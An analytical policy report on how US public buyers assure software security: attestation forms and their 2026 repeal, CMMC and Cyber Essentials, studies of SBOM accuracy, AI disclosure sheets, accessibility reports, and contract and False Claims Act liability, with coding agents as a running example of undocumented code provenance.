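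A contractor could probably sign the form even if its records credited each change to the employee who approved it and did not mention the coding agent that wrote it, because the form did not specify that provenance includes who or what wrote the code. A more useful clause required suppliers to take reasonable steps to document, and minimize the use of, any software product that creates "undue risk" in their development environments. A coding agent that can run commands and download packages might well fall under that clause, but again the supplier would judge whether the risk was undue.

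Suppliers obtained other changes too. An industry coalition had objected to a promise to notify "all impacted agencies" when the supplier stopped following the practices, because a company may not know which agencies use its product. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that CISA limited the duty to agencies that had received the form. CISA also exempted open-source and proprietary components from other producers, although the supplier still had to manage the risks of using them. In the benefits system, the contractor's signature would not have shown that the developers of its open-source packages followed any of the four practices.

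The attestation stayed binding for future versions of a named product until the supplier gave notice that its practices no longer conformed. This suits software that changes daily, because a certificate for one version soon applies only to an old one. The attestation could cover future versions only because the supplier vouched for its practices rather than for any particular version.

### Who could check

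An agency could start using software as soon as it had a properly signed form. The agency could ask for more, such as the output of security tools or a list of components, and for critical software it could require an outside assessment. Suppliers could also submit such an assessment instead of signing. The assessor had to be certified by FedRAMP or approved in writing by an agency official.

If a supplier could not promise one of the practices, an agency could still accept its software, provided the supplier identified the gap, described how it was limiting the risk and submitted a plan for closing the gap. These disclosures may have been the most informative paperwork in the system, because an agency could learn from them where to look for problems, but a less honest supplier with the same gap could avoid making them by signing the promise anyway.

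Outsiders could see little of what suppliers told the government about their security. Young told agencies to keep the explanations of gaps off the internet, and CISA did the same for outside assessments. The federal data catalogue lists CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, where suppliers uploaded their forms, as non-public. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of a company's weaknesses would help attackers. But unless a supplier chose to publish its own statement, security researchers and rival bidders could not compare it with what they knew about the product. Checking was left to agency staff, who had to read statements from many suppliers, and to investigators, who would normally get involved after something had gone wrong.

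Biden tried to strengthen the checks with Executive Order 14144, signed in his last week in office in January 2025. Suppliers would have had to submit machine-readable attestations together with technical evidence, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*. CISA would have checked centrally that the forms were complete and told suppliers and agencies about any deficiencies. A complete form can still be false, but reviewers could have compared it with the evidence.

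President Donald Trump removed these provisions that June. The White House said in a fact sheet that the earlier order micromanaged technical decisions that agencies could make better, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). A separate proposal to add attestations to the federal purchasing rules has been open since 2023 but has not produced a rule. The government therefore ended the mandate without trying attestations backed by evidence.

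### The repeal

Trump's budget director, Russell Vought (2026), rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05). He wrote that they had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that they had kept agencies from developing their own requirements and had ignored insecure hardware. Under the new memorandum, each agency head is responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of software and hardware and have assurance policies that fit their risks. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM on request.

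Supporters of the repeal had practical complaints. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies added their own questions even after the common form existed, and that companies with many products and versions faced a lot of paperwork. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the form had diverted resources from managing real risk. In Nextgov/FCW's *OMB reverses Biden-era software attestation order* (2026), Mitch Herckis, a former White House technology official who now works for the security company Wiz, favoured SBOMs on demand because software is "always changing".

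Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cybersecurity policy in the Biden White House, disputed the burden in an interview for CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, citing the government's own estimate that the form took three hours and 20 minutes. Both accounts of the burden can be right. A company that signed once for all its products would spend only that long, while one that had to file separately for 300 products would spend 1,000 hours. CISA allowed company-wide statements, so much of the paperwork probably came from how agencies applied the policy. The estimate also covers only completing the form, not changing how a company works, which is the part that might improve security.

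Schwartz also objected that some agencies had asked companies to vouch for products well past the end of their supported life, which the companies could not do. Some of these requests may have gone beyond the policy, which did not cover old software without a major update. But if an agency still uses a product, it needs to know whether the supplier can honestly vouch for it, and asking is one way to find out.

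James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former government official, argued that "the real burden" was suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security. If he is right, the form had some value, because executives would think harder before signing a statement that could be used against them. Leiserson likewise saw the form as a backstop that made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that broke its promises. Fear of liability also gives suppliers a reason to lobby for vaguer promises, which are harder to prove false.

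Vought was justified in calling the processes unproven. None of the officials and lobbyists quoted in the dispute offered figures on whether suppliers had changed their practices or whether their software had fewer flaws. However, Vought gave no evidence that separate requirements for each agency would work better. He identified a real gap on hardware, but OMB could have filled it without dropping the software rules. Friedman made the best practical argument for a common form. It spared suppliers from having to meet dozens of different approaches, and it was meant for agencies without the staff to design their own, which now have more discretion but no more staff.

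### What agencies have done since

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the federal government. Koses's *Acquisition Letter MV-2026-01 and GSA Class Deviation CD-2026-02 Supplement 2* cancelled GSA's internal rules for ensuring that it bought and used only approved software, on the grounds that they had been based on M-22-18. GSA's copy of the form, *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), is cleared for use until 31 March 2027, so agencies that still want signed attestations can use it.

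Other guidance has not been updated. After the repeal, NASA SEWP's web page for buyers, *Software Attestation*, still presented M-22-18 as binding and recommended checking CISA's repository before a purchase. Other agencies can also buy through SEWP, so the old requirement may stay in use for a while just because buyers follow the page.

The Pentagon has moved towards more checking. Under its Software Fast Track initiative, which aims to approve software more quickly, it plans to have third parties audit compliance with SP 800-218, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. Officials collected more than 400 responses from industry. MeriTalk reported that companies broadly agreed on what secure development involves but did not know what the department would accept as a valid attestation, what evidence it wanted or how often.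 According to the Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, half of the organisations that described their auditing had both internal and external audits. An outside check would be less new to them, though companies that responded may be better prepared than most.

Lawyers expect requirements to diverge. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes the form as one of the few cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors across all federal agencies, and advises companies to track their duties by agency or even by contract. Several agencies had already modified the form. A state agency buying a benefits system was never subject to the mandate, but it could still copy the four promises into its contract and replace "to the greatest extent feasible" with a list of the records it wants.

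### When outsiders checked defence contractors' scores

Since the end of 2017, companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to follow NIST SP 800-171. The version the Pentagon uses contains 110 security requirements for a contractor's computers, premises and staff. From late 2020 these companies also had to give the Pentagon a score, which most worked out for themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, and the worst possible score is −203. A score is more informative than a signature, because a company can report partial compliance and the Pentagon can see how far the company falls short.

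The scores were only as reliable as the companies' own reviews. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct its report until June 2023, after receiving a federal subpoena. These facts come from a settlement with the Justice Department, so the case is probably extreme. But it shows that a self-reported score can be wrong by 246 points, more than three-quarters of the scale.

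Wider audits found weaknesses too. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently use multi-factor authentication or strong passwords, and did not always fix known vulnerabilities. The auditors did not choose contractors at random, so their findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry. Across five audits published between 2018 and 2023, the inspector general also found that Pentagon contracting officials had not set up ways to verify that contractors met the requirements they had agreed to, and for years the department mostly relied on the contractors' own assurances.

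The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) keeps these requirements but changes who checks them. Companies with only basic contract information still assess themselves each year against 15 simple requirements. Companies with more sensitive information must meet all 110, and an outside firm will assess most of them every three years. Government assessors handle a small group with the most sensitive work. Between assessments, a company official must affirm every year that the company still complies, so the program still relies partly on the supplier's own statement.

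CMMC's first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase, in which contracts begin to require certificates from outside assessors, was scheduled to begin on 10 November 2026, according to the software security company Anchore. GSA has complicated compliance for companies that serve both civilian and military agencies, because a guide it released in January 2026 requires a newer revision of SP 800-171 than CMMC does, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

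In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside assessment and the yearly affirmations, compared with about $37,000 if it assessed itself. These figures exclude the cost of meeting the requirements, which already applied to contractors. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside certificate eventually, but fewer than 100 assessment firms had authorisation when the first phase began. If 100 firms shared the work equally over three years, each would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, roughly one every working day. The department is phasing in the requirement over three years partly for this reason, but a shortage of assessors could still lead it to grant waivers or accept hurried assessments.

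The contractor also chooses and pays its assessor, as suppliers do with the laboratories that certify products. A CMMC assessment checks how the contractor protects government information on its own systems, but it does not test the software the contractor delivers. If the state required the same certificate for its benefits system, it would have more reason to trust the contractor with test data about real families, but no more reason to believe that the rules engine was correct.

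### Cyber Essentials

Britain has a cheaper compromise, a certificate called Cyber Essentials. Since October 2014, suppliers bidding for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services have had to hold it or show that they meet equivalent standards. It covers five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, prompt security updates, control over user accounts and protection against malware. A company answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs to confirm the answers, and an outside assessor marks them. The assessor tests the company's computers only if the company applies for the more expensive Cyber Essentials Plus. The basic certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds a year.

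There is good evidence that the controls work. Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University examined how 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet would affect small companies' networks, with and without the five controls. The controls fully or partly countered nearly all of them. Because the researchers compared the same networks, the result cannot be explained by some companies being more careful than others. But they assumed that the controls were properly in place, which a buyer reading a questionnaire cannot be sure of. They also concentrated on attacks using widely available tools, whereas the SolarWinds attackers wrote their own.

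Evidence about certified companies is harder to interpret. In the government's 2024 evaluation, most certified organisations said they were confident that the scheme protected them against common attacks, but confidence does not measure how often attackers got in. Insurance claims are a better measure, and the government reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer claims than those without. However, a company that volunteers for certification may already have had competent IT staff and careful managers. Such a company would probably have made fewer claims anyway, so certification cannot account for the whole 92%.

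Compulsory schemes help to separate the two explanations because they include companies that would not have volunteered. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the roughly 2,800 small firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents among them fell by about 80%. But this only compares the firms before and after, with no similar group of exempt firms, and other security improvements over the same period may have contributed. An outsider also tested these firms' computers, so the result is better evidence about checked controls than about a signed questionnaire. Government buyers could run a stronger test by introducing a requirement for some groups of suppliers earlier than for others and comparing their incidents in the meantime.

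## What do buyers learn when suppliers must disclose what is in their products?

When the White House stopped requiring signed attestations in January 2026, it left agencies free to demand a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their contracts. An agency can compare an SBOM, which lists a product's components, with the software it received, whereas it has to trust the supplier when it accepts a signed attestation. Public buyers also ask suppliers to answer standard questions about their AI systems and to report how well people with disabilities can use their products. Experience with these disclosures gives some idea of what agencies would learn if suppliers also had to say which code AI wrote.

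### What an SBOM contains

An SBOM has an entry for each component of a program. Here is a short one, in a common format called CycloneDX, for a library that Java programs use to write activity logs:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "logback-classic",
  "version": "1.2.3",
  "purl": "pkg:maven/ch.qos.logback/logback-classic@1.2.3"
}
```

The last line is a package address that other software can look up automatically. It points to version 1.2.3 of the library in Maven, the main public collection of Java packages. The SBOM also records which components depend on which others. A contractor may choose only a few dozen packages, but those packages depend on others, known as transitive dependencies, and a flaw in any of them can expose the whole system.

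In 2021 the US government published a list of seven facts that every SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026), which the agency wrote with partners in 13 other countries, replaced it with a list of 17. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, with which tool and at what stage of development. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and dependencies, plus a hash and the method used to calculate it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and a buyer can recompute it to confirm that the file it received is the one the SBOM describes.

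The new guidance also asks suppliers to issue a new SBOM with every release and to list all transitive dependencies in it. A supplier that leaves a field empty should say whether it does not know the answer or is withholding it. The guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires suppliers to follow it.

None of the 17 fields records whether a person or an AI model wrote a component. The producer field comes closest, but it names an organisation. If coding agents wrote the rules engine for the benefits system, the contractor would list itself as the producer, and the entry would be correct. CISA suggests that developers who paste in code from another project list that project as a dependency. But an agent may reproduce such code without identifying its source, and then the contractor has nothing to list.

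### Matching an SBOM to a new flaw

Agencies mainly want SBOMs so that they can react quickly when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. The process has four steps:

1. A researcher or supplier reports the flaw, and a public database records which versions of the package have it.
2. The agency's software searches its stored SBOMs for those versions.
3. For each match, the agency finds out whether attackers can exploit the flaw in that product. A product may contain a flawed library but never use the flawed part, and suppliers can announce this in a machine-readable advisory.
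4. The agency installs a fix, disconnects the system or decides that the problem can wait.

*Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with Log4j, a Java logging library in which researchers found a severe flaw in 2021. An organisation with SBOMs could look up which of its programs contained the library, while one without them had to search its systems or ask each supplier.

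An agency also needs to rule out unaffected systems so that its staff can concentrate on the ones at risk. CISA wants buyers to be able to rule out a product if its SBOM does not list the flawed component, but they can do this safely only when the SBOM is complete.

### How accurate are SBOMs?

Few open-source projects publish SBOMs. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 repositories, most of them popular, on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted only SBOMs that developers had made for a practical purpose, such as managing security or licences, and excluded test files and research samples. They found 620 such files in 152 repositories, about 0.6% of those searched. Commercial suppliers may send SBOMs privately to their customers, so the figure does not measure what agencies receive. But it means that the contractor for the benefits system would have to work out for itself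 what most of its open-source packages contain.

The 620 files averaged 7.07 out of 10 on an automated quality test. The test mostly checks whether the expected fields are present and properly formatted, so a tidy list that omits half the components could score well.

In *JBomAudit*, Xiao, Kirat and colleagues checked SBOMs against the software they described. They collected 47,042 SBOMs that Java developers had published on Maven and found the matching program files for 25,882 of them. Their tool unpacked each program, worked out which packages its code used, and compared those packages with the SBOM. The researchers tested the tool on a set of programs whose dependencies they had established separately. About 88% of the errors it reported were real, and it found about 89% of all the real errors.

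Each of the seven facts on the 2021 list appeared in over 86% of the SBOMs, and most appeared in all of them. However, 7,907 SBOMs, or 31% of those checked, left out at least one package that the program used directly. Those SBOMs were missing about six such packages each. Nine in ten omitted at least one transitive dependency.

Three-quarters of the SBOMs also listed packages that the program did not use. This figure probably overstates the harm, because the developers expected the customer's own system to supply most of the extra packages. A flaw in such a package could still matter to the customer, even though the package was not in the delivered file.

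The library in the example entry above, logback-classic 1.2.3, was one of the missing packages. An Apache database driver used it, but the driver's SBOM did not list it. The library had a flaw rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and its own dependencies had 20 more, six of them critical. When Xiao and colleagues loaded the SBOM into a popular vulnerability tracker, it reported none of these flaws, so an agency relying on the tracker would have concluded that it had nothing to fix.

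Most of these errors came from the way developers make SBOMs. Two plug-ins had generated 99.9% of the SBOMs, and each reads a single file in which developers declare the packages they intend to use, so any errors in that file carry over to the SBOM. Of the direct dependencies missing from SBOMs, 77% were also missing from the declaration file. A developer can therefore use a standard tool in the normal way and produce an incorrect SBOM without knowing it.

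Other tools do no better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six of them on 3,287 projects written in C or C++, Java and Python. For each pair of tools, the researchers divided the number of packages that both had found by the length of the longer list:

agreement = packages on both lists ÷ packages on the longer list

If one tool lists 100 packages, another lists 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the agreement is 20%. Average agreement was 7.8% for C and C++, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of what belongs on the list. A tool that reports only direct dependencies will have low agreement with one that reports all dependencies, even if neither list contains an error.

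To measure the tools' mistakes, the researchers worked out by hand which packages 100 of the Python projects used. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages on average, but it produced usable results for only 36 of the projects. Another tool found none. The developers had not specified a version for about three-quarters of the packages, so no tool could have determined it from the project's files. Without a version, an agency can't tell whether it has the flawed release or the repaired one. The benefits agency could avoid much of this problem by requiring the contractor to specify the exact version of every package and to generate the SBOM during the build.

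All six tools filled in every field that the SBOM formats require. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusion of completeness", because those fields mostly describe the SBOM rather than the software. They repeated the experiment a year later with newer versions of the tools, and the tools' results agreed no better. CISA wrote in 2026 that data quality had improved so much since 2021 that buyers could expect SBOMs to be accurate. Quality may well have improved before Wang's first test in 2024, but a tool that misses two packages in five is not accurate enough to rule a system out.

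CISA's guidance does not cover checking whether an SBOM is accurate and complete. The agency mentions that buyers can scan the delivered program for components the supplier did not list, but leaves that decision to them.

### Do agencies read the SBOMs they collect?

There is little public evidence about what agencies do with the SBOMs they receive. Surveys of the software industry suggest that producing SBOMs is more common than using them. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. In one survey of 138 practitioners, 31 used SBOMs they had received, and 20 of those 31 did so every week. In another, by the Linux Foundation, 90% of organisations had started work on SBOMs or planned to. Many organisations may therefore have an SBOM programme but nobody who regularly consults the SBOMs.

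NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* warns federal buyers that collecting SBOM data will probably not make them more secure if they cannot take it in, analyse it and act on it. It advises them to connect their stored SBOMs to a system that alerts them when a new flaw appears. An agency that just attaches each SBOM to the contract has met the requirement to obtain one, but it will still have to search the SBOMs by hand to find out whether a flaw affects its software.

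What buyers learn also depends on when they get the SBOM. If a contract entitles an agency to one only on request, the agency may not ask until a flaw is in the news and every other customer is asking too. A six-month-old SBOM may be badly out of date for a system that coding agents change every day. CISA acknowledges a similar difficulty with cloud services, where a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm suppliers and buyers, and suggests that buyers could fetch snapshots automatically.

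### Bills of materials for AI models

Cybersecurity agencies have extended the idea to products that contain AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an SBOM for an AI system should include, in addition to the ordinary fields. The list covers seven groups of information, on the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance. For each model, the supplier would give the name, version, producer, licence and known limitations, some details of its training, and any earlier model it was developed from.

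The guidance in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) is voluntary and will probably change. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency that published it, expects revisions as the technology develops.

These fields describe AI that runs inside the product. If the benefits system used a model to read scanned payslips, the contractor would list that model, and the agency could check whether a newly reported weakness affected it. The coding agents do their work before delivery and are not part of the finished system, so the contractor could complete all seven groups without mentioning them. Officials could adapt the model fields to record which coding agent and version a supplier used, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group did not write them for that purpose.

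### The GovAI Coalition FactSheet

State and local governments have tried a less technical kind of disclosure. The GovAI Coalition, which American public bodies formed in 2023, has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about how an AI system works, what data its developers trained it on, how well it performs and who oversees it. Suppliers write answers in text boxes, and the Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable collection. Coalition staff mainly check that a sheet is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

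*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined all 39 sheets that suppliers had submitted to the Coalition by October 2025. Two reviewers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the answers from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The researchers also interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

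Suppliers were best at describing their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score for describing training data. One supplier wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Ten sheets got the middle score, typically because the supplier named a type of data, such as public web pages, but didn't say where it came from or whom it represented.

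Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some other suppliers gave a number without the information needed to interpret it, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". A buyer cannot compare that figure with a rival's 85%, because one company may have used harder questions than the other. None of the suppliers reported results on a public dataset, which would have let someone else repeat the test.

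The interviews help explain the gaps. Many agencies hoped to use the document to judge quality and risk, while suppliers saw it as a chance to advertise, since customers might first come across their product in the Coalition's public collection. Suppliers also worried that competitors would learn their methods from the collection or through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and could not describe its training data. Similarly, a contractor that rents its coding agents could say which model it used, but probably not what code it was trained on.

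Some results may be missing simply because the supplier never did the test. An agency cannot tell from a blank box whether the supplier is protecting a secret, lacks access to the information or has nothing to report. The Coalition could borrow the rule from CISA's new SBOM guidance and require suppliers to state which reason applies. The answer "not tested" would be useful to an agency about to rely on the system.

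Kuehnert and colleagues advise the Coalition not to award quality certificates based on these sheets alone, and local governments not to treat the sheets as technical evaluations. They still consider the sheets useful at the start of a purchase. For example, one supplier wrote that poor outcomes "totally depend on the use case", and an agency could respond by describing its own use case and asking again. An agency interviewee described a supplier that answered imperfectly but openly because it did not expect to be caught out. The researchers suggest that agencies follow up with independent audits, trials and tests of the product.

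This advice fits the evidence, with some limits. The 39 sheets came from companies that had chosen to deal with the Coalition, and suppliers facing a compulsory form might write more, or less for fear of liability. The study did not measure whether agencies that used the sheets to start a conversation made better purchases. Follow-up questions take time and some technical knowledge, and many small governments are short of both.

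### Accessibility reports under Section 508

US agencies have much longer experience with a disclosure about how well a product works. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that people with disabilities can use. A blind applicant for food assistance, for example, may rely on a screen reader, a program that reads a web page aloud. If the code doesn't label the form's income box, the applicant hears that there is a box but not what to enter in it.

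Suppliers usually describe how accessible their products are on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, which an industry association maintains. The completed form is called an accessibility conformance report. The supplier marks each standard, including 38 criteria for web content, as supported, partially supported, not supported or not applicable, and can add remarks. Section 508 does not bind state agencies, but many of them ask for the same report.

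These criteria are much more specific than the FactSheet's questions. One concerns the contrast between text and its background, which anyone can calculate:

contrast = (*L*<sub>1</sub> + 0.05) ÷ (*L*<sub>2</sub> + 0.05)

Here *L*<sub>1</sub> is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*<sub>2</sub> that of the darker one, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. A buyer can check this on every page in minutes with a program, without the supplier's permission or source code. Other criteria need a person to check them. Software can detect that a picture has no text description, but it cannot reliably judge whether a description would help someone who cannot see the picture.

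Suppliers still get these reports wrong, even though buyers can check them. In 2015 the librarian Laura DeLancey ran automated scans on databases that university libraries subscribe to and found that some of the suppliers' claims were inaccurate. A report may be wrong because the supplier tested an early version, misunderstood a criterion or had its sales staff fill in the form.

Congress has since ordered yearly assessments of accessibility across the federal government. In the first, which GSA published in 2023, agencies reported that less than 30% of their most-viewed web pages, documents and other technology fully met the standards. The figure includes material that agencies made themselves, and nobody checked the results against suppliers' reports product by product, so it doesn't measure how many of those reports were false. But by then suppliers had been filling in the template for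 about two decades, and that had not been enough to make federal technology accessible.

The law also limits what an honest report can achieve. If no product on the market fully meets the standards, an agency may buy the one that meets them best, which is reasonable because the agency still needs the software. But this means a supplier can admit to several failures and still win the contract. It then has little reason to repair them unless the contract requires the repairs by a deadline.

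### When a disclosure changes what a buyer does

A standard form helps most when it standardises the answers as well as the questions. An agency can search ten thousand SBOMs for one version of one package, but someone has to read each FactSheet. The agency can also check some disclosures against the delivered program, by scanning it for missing components or measuring the contrast on a page. It has to take the supplier's word for what a FactSheet says about training data and internal tests, because it has access to neither.

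Checking disclosures can improve them. Xiao and colleagues reported errors to the maintainers of 13 projects, and six had corrected their latest SBOMs by the time the study appeared. These maintainers were volunteers and companies with no contract at stake. A paying customer could expect a better response if it checks the disclosures and the supplier knows it will.

As part of its acceptance test, the benefits agency could scan each release, compare the result with the contractor's SBOM and withhold payment until the contractor had explained any difference. A statement about which code AI wrote would be harder to test, because the finished program normally carries no reliable trace of its author. The agency would also have to decide in advance how to use that information, such as by testing the AI-written parts more heavily, or it would go unused.

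## Who pays when public software fails?

Certificates, signed statements and disclosures are meant to prevent failures, or at least to warn the buyer. Liability rules determine who bears the loss when software fails. With public systems, the loss usually falls first on people who had no part in the purchase. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee, using an eligibility system that Deloitte had built, had unlawfully ended Medicaid coverage for thousands of people. The families had sued the head of the state's Medicaid agency because their legal right to coverage was against the state and they had no contract with Deloitte. Whether a state can then recover its own costs from its supplier depends mostly on their contract.

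### Contract remedies and their limits

A software contract usually gives the agency several remedies. Under a warranty, the supplier promises that the software will meet its specification for a set period and fixes any faults that appear in that time. Under an indemnity, the supplier covers the agency's losses from claims by third parties, such as people who sue over leaked records. The agency can also withhold part of the price until the software passes its tests. This is often the most practical remedy, because the agency already has the money and does not need to go to court. Finally, the agency can terminate the contract and perhaps charge the supplier for the extra cost of a replacement, but this is difficult when no other company can run a system the agency needs every day, such as one that pays benefits.

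Once a federal agency has accepted a delivery under the standard clauses, it can generally reject the work only for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes. A warranty may last only a year after acceptance. If the contractor's coding agents rewrite the income calculation in the third year, the new code may never be under warranty unless the contract provides a new warranty with each release.

Suppliers use caps and disclaimers to limit what they might have to pay. A cap sets the most a supplier will pay in total, often one year's fees. Disclaimers exclude whole types of loss, especially consequential losses, which are those a failure causes beyond the cost of repairing the product. Even the US government's standard clause for commercial purchases has long excluded consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted, unless the supplier gave an express warranty.

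Suppose the contractor charges the state $24 million a year to run and modify the benefits system, and the contract caps its liability at one year's fees. A fault exposes applicants' records and wrongly ends their coverage, and the state spends $40 million on notices, extra caseworkers and legal claims. The state can recover at most $24 million from the contractor, so it must cover at least $16 million itself. If the contract also excludes consequential losses, the state may recover little more than the cost of correcting the code.

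Without a liability cap, a single failure could bankrupt a small company, so only large companies would bid, and they would charge for the risk. A compromise is to keep the cap for ordinary mistakes and raise or remove it for data breaches and deliberate violations.

If a coding agent introduced the fault, the contractor is normally still responsible, because it promised working software and chose its own tools. It will have trouble passing the loss on, because companies that sell coding agents usually disclaim the accuracy of their models' output and cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid. The contractor therefore has a financial reason to check the agents' work, but only for losses up to the cap on its own liability.

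### When the supplier followed the specification

A supplier may also escape liability by showing that it built what the government asked for. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court set out what became known as the government contractor defence. A contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

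1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that officials have to weigh safety against other needs, and that contractors facing lawsuits over those decisions would charge the government more. The third condition removes a contractor's incentive to keep quiet about risks. Courts disagree about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment. Because the defence protects federal interests, a state's contractor cannot assume that it applies.

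Contract law has a similar rule that applies more widely. Since *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor that follows a buyer's detailed design has generally not been responsible for faults in that design. If the state's specification required the contractor to check Medicaid renewals by household, the state would probably bear the cost of that error. If it required only that renewals comply with federal law, the contractor would have chosen the method and would have a much weaker defense.

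Coding agents make many small design choices that no official considers, so a contractor would struggle to argue that the government had approved those choices in precise terms. The contractor might ask officials to sign off a long design document that its agents had drafted, but courts applying the *Boyle* defence have generally refused to count a rubber stamp as approval.

Certificates can protect people from blame. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020) argued that outside evaluation was meant to expose risks but had instead become "a liability shield", above all for government bodies and for banks and other regulated companies. An official who bought a certified product can defend the purchase even if the product was a poor choice.

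### How the False Claims Act works

The US government has a stronger remedy when a supplier has been dishonest. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors had cheated the government during the Civil War. Justice Clarence Thomas (2016), in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States*, explained its main requirements for a unanimous Supreme Court. A case has five parts:

1. **A false claim.** A company asks for payment and misrepresents what it is supplying. The request can go to a state that is spending federal money, so the benefits contractor's invoices could qualify. A half-truth can be enough, such as a bill for specific services that omits a serious breach of the rules for providing them.
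2. **Knowledge.** The company knows that the claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. Courts look at what the company itself believed, and an honest mistake does not count.
3. **Materiality.** The misrepresentation could naturally influence the government's decision to pay.
4. **Damages.** The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the penalty to between about $14,000 and $29,000.
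5. **A whistleblower, in many cases.** A private person can sue on the government's behalf. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the money if the department does so, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

The knowledge requirement protects a contractor whose coding agent introduced a fault that nobody noticed, but it would not protect a manager who certified that engineers had reviewed every change while knowing that the agents released most changes without review. The government would have to show that the certification was false and that it mattered to payment, but not that the code was faulty.

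### The cybersecurity settlements

The government recovered $6.8 billion under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, both records, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counted nine cybersecurity settlements that year, worth just over $52 million, or less than 1% of the amount recovered.

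Most of these cases concern how suppliers protected government information on their own networks. In one of the larger ones, the aerospace company ILC Dover and a sister company agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reported allegations that the companies billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA between 2018 and 2024 while knowing they did not meet the contracts' security requirements. They allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and did not write the required security plans. Their parent company, which bought ILC Dover in 2024, said it had since fixed the problems, and settled without admitting liability.

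Also in 2026, Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and ventilation systems, agreed to pay $5 million over contracts with four departments and agencies, according to Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*. In 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million over conduct that the Justice Department said took place between 2015 and 2021.

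Smaller companies have settled too. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, had given itself a perfect security score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Swiss Automation, which makes metal parts for larger defence contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 for allegedly failing to protect technical drawings, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. Its case shows that security duties passed down to subcontractors can have financial consequences.

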